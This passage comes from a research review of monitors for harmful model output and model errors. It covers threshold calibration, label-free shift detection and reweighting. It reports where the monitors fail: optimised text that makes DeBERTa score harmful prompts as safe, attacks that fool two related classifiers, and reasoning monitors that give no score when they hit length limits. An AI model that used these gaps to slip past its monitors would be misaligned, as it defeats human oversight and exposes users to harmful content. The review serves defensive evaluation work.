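An operator who wants early alarms can keep the original ratio and choose the cutoff from unsafe runs instead of safe ones. If the error budget is split as in the paper, a 1% miss target would require at least 765 unsafe calibration runs.

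Schirmer and colleagues calibrated a threshold in this way, but directly on the scores. As the 2022 section described, this kept the miss rate on incorrect mathematics solutions at the chosen level. The solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. False alarms were more frequent for Claude, which Schirmer and colleagues connect to its larger share of correct solutions. That share alone can't explain the difference, because the false-alarm rate is calculated only from correct solutions. Claude's errors may be harder to spot. There are also fewer of them to calibrate on, which forces a more cautious threshold.

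### A good threshold on a weak score

Schirmer and colleagues limited false alarms from a monitor for harmful text and measured how many unsafe cases it caught. It caught nearly all of them on FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges with a language model, but less than 80% on recorded red-team conversations, even when they allowed more false alarms.

The researchers scored FineHarm with a small model fine-tuned on that dataset to recognise harm word by word, and the red-team conversations with Llama Guard, which had not been trained for this specific task. Each monitor's calibration and test data came from the same source, so distribution shift did not cause the drop below 80%. Any drop caused by a new attack would be in addition to this one.

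In a test on Mistral's mathematics solutions, performance also depended on the score. With about 30% false alarms permitted, a monitor that used a separate model trained to check mathematical steps caught more than 90% of incorrect solutions. A monitor that used Mistral's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no compute, caught about half.

The simple threshold also raised its alarms earlier on average than E-valuator in the mathematics test and on both collections of harmful text. This average includes only the unsafe cases that a method caught, so a method that catches difficult cases late looks slower than one that misses them. Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite order on the same collection of mathematics problems with a different scoring model, so which approach is faster probably depends on the scores. With up to 30% false alarms allowed, their tests showed E-valuator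 stopping failed runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the alternatives, including a calibrated threshold, took at least 6.8.

Schirmer and colleagues also tested the version of E-valuator that takes its cutoff directly from Ville's inequality. On Mistral's solutions, it raised false alarms more often than allowed, whether the limit was 5% or 10%. The betting test for the miss rate doesn't have this problem, because its guarantee holds even if its bets are inaccurate.

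### Warnings that depend on the monitor noticing

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether changes in a monitor's scores can be used to detect a shift without labels. The monitors were Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. Each received 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a shifted source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks.

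The test compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first ones in the stream and finds the score where the share above it differs most between the two groups. If 5% of the first scores and 45% of the latest are above 0.5, the gap at 0.5 is 40 percentage points. Leong set the limit for a warning from the largest gaps in 50 harmless streams, then kept it fixed. No theorem bounds the probability of a false warning over the whole stream.

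All 800 runs produced a warning. Leong counted 694 of them (86.8%) as successful detections, because the warning came after the shift began and a parallel stream without a shift produced none. With the shorter window, these detections took 39.7 shifted prompts on average. The delay was about 24 prompts for DeBERTa on jailbreaks and 94 for Llama Guard on prompts that mixed English with other languages.

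These figures do not measure how well the test detects misses. As Leong points out, the stream changes from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so a warning can reflect only the new mix. A classifier that recognised every harmful prompt would produce the largest jump in scores and a very quick warning, even though it missed nothing.

A smaller experiment came closer to the case that matters. Leong used 22 harmful prompts with added text that an algorithm had optimised until DeBERTa scored them as safe. When DeBERTa was the monitor, the test failed to detect the shift in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for ordinary prompts, and the test detected the shift in 14 of 40 runs. It therefore did worst on the monitor that was being fooled. (The software cut texts to 1,000 characters, which removed the added text from four of the 22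 prompts. It also left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples meant to hide a harmful request in a long prompt.)

Rare attacks are even harder to detect. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, harmful prompts had to make up 20% of the stream before the test detected them in at least 80% of runs. CUSUM, a test that accumulates small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took about 930 prompts to detect them. Both percentages are well above the 0.6% of episodes that are disguised requests in the first section's example. False warnings also rose, from 4.3% to 23.4%, when Leong added coding questions, creative writing and other harmless traffic.

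### Reweighting that stopped working unnoticed

After a warning, Leong's system tries to make its prediction sets reliable again by reweighting the calibration cases. This 2019 method was designed for a known shift, but here the system has to estimate the shift. It trains a logistic regression to tell old prompts from new ones, using a classifier's internal representation of each prompt, which consists of 768 to 4,096 numbers. Calibration prompts that resemble the new ones should then get more weight.

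For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated the calibration prompts from the new ones perfectly. It therefore treated none of the 300 calibration prompts as similar to the new ones and gave them all the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights are almost the same as no reweighting. The failure is easy to overlook because the usual diagnostic, the effective sample size, was 300 out of 300, which normally indicates no problem with the weights.

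On paraphrased harmful requests, reweighting raised DeBERTa's coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%, against a 90% target. It raised coverage for the other three models by at most 1.5 percentage points. On jailbreak prompts, compressing each representation to 32 numbers prevented the collapse for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, and their coverage rose to 88.5% and 89.5%, respectively.

Some of the collapse comes from overfitting. Leong split one set of harmless prompts at random and trained the regression on Text-Moderation's representations to tell the halves apart. The regression reached 94% accuracy on its training prompts but was no better than chance on others, and 30% of the weights still fell to the minimum.

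The coverage figures are weak evidence about milder shifts, because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones harmful, a shift that reweighting is not designed for. But the warning about the weights applies more widely. *CoFact* (2026), a method for keeping language models' answers factual as the mix of questions changes, also reweights calibration cases with estimated ratios, which it updates as it runs.

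### Misses that a second model can find

Comparing two monitors can reveal some misses without human labels. In Leong's tests, Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 attack prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe, and Text-Moderation flagged 46. An operator could audit such disagreements more often than other unflagged episodes. But an attacker can learn to fool both monitors. In one test, an attack with full access to two closely related classifiers left both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts.

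Leong also found misses that no threshold setting would reveal. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can reach their length limit before they give a score, and the software may then fill in a default value. With a limit of 16 tokens (short pieces of text), OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts.

With o3, half of the scores were valid at a limit of 46 tokens for harmless prompts, but only at 117 tokens for harmful prompts containing text optimised to evade detection. At any limit between 46 and 117, o3 returns valid scores for most harmless prompts but not for most attacks, so testing with harmless prompts would not reveal the fault. If missing scores are replaced by a low default value, an adaptive threshold could catch these attacks only by falling to that value. Treating a missing score as an alarm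 solves the problem directly.

### What each test supports

None of these tests measured an adaptive monitor's false-negative rate against attackers who change their methods, and neither did Kotte's transfers between datasets or the WildGuardMix test.

| Test | Threshold during deployment | What the method limits | Claim it supports about misses under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, simulated cars | Adapts, with a label for every step | Prediction errors per time step, in the long run | Adapting reduced misses in two of three unfamiliar conditions, but a 10% error target was compatible with missing 44% of breaches |
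| *Beyond Reactivity*, factual answers | Adapts, with a varying step size | Error rate over answers | The error rate returns to its target sooner after an abrupt shift |
| Hu and colleagues, malicious prompts | Adapts, without labels | Malicious share of accepted prompts, up to a small excess | Control without labels is possible when attacks visibly change the distribution of scores |
| Sadhuka and colleagues, agents' runs | Fixed | False alarms per run | None, because calibration and test runs came from the same source |
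| Schirmer and colleagues, solutions and conversations | Fixed | False alarms or misses per sequence | None, for the same reason; without a shift, the miss limit held on mathematics solutions |
| Leong, four safety classifiers | Fixed, with reweighting after a warning | Nothing guaranteed; false warnings limited by simulation | Score changes reveal attacks that the monitor notices, and seldom those that fool it |
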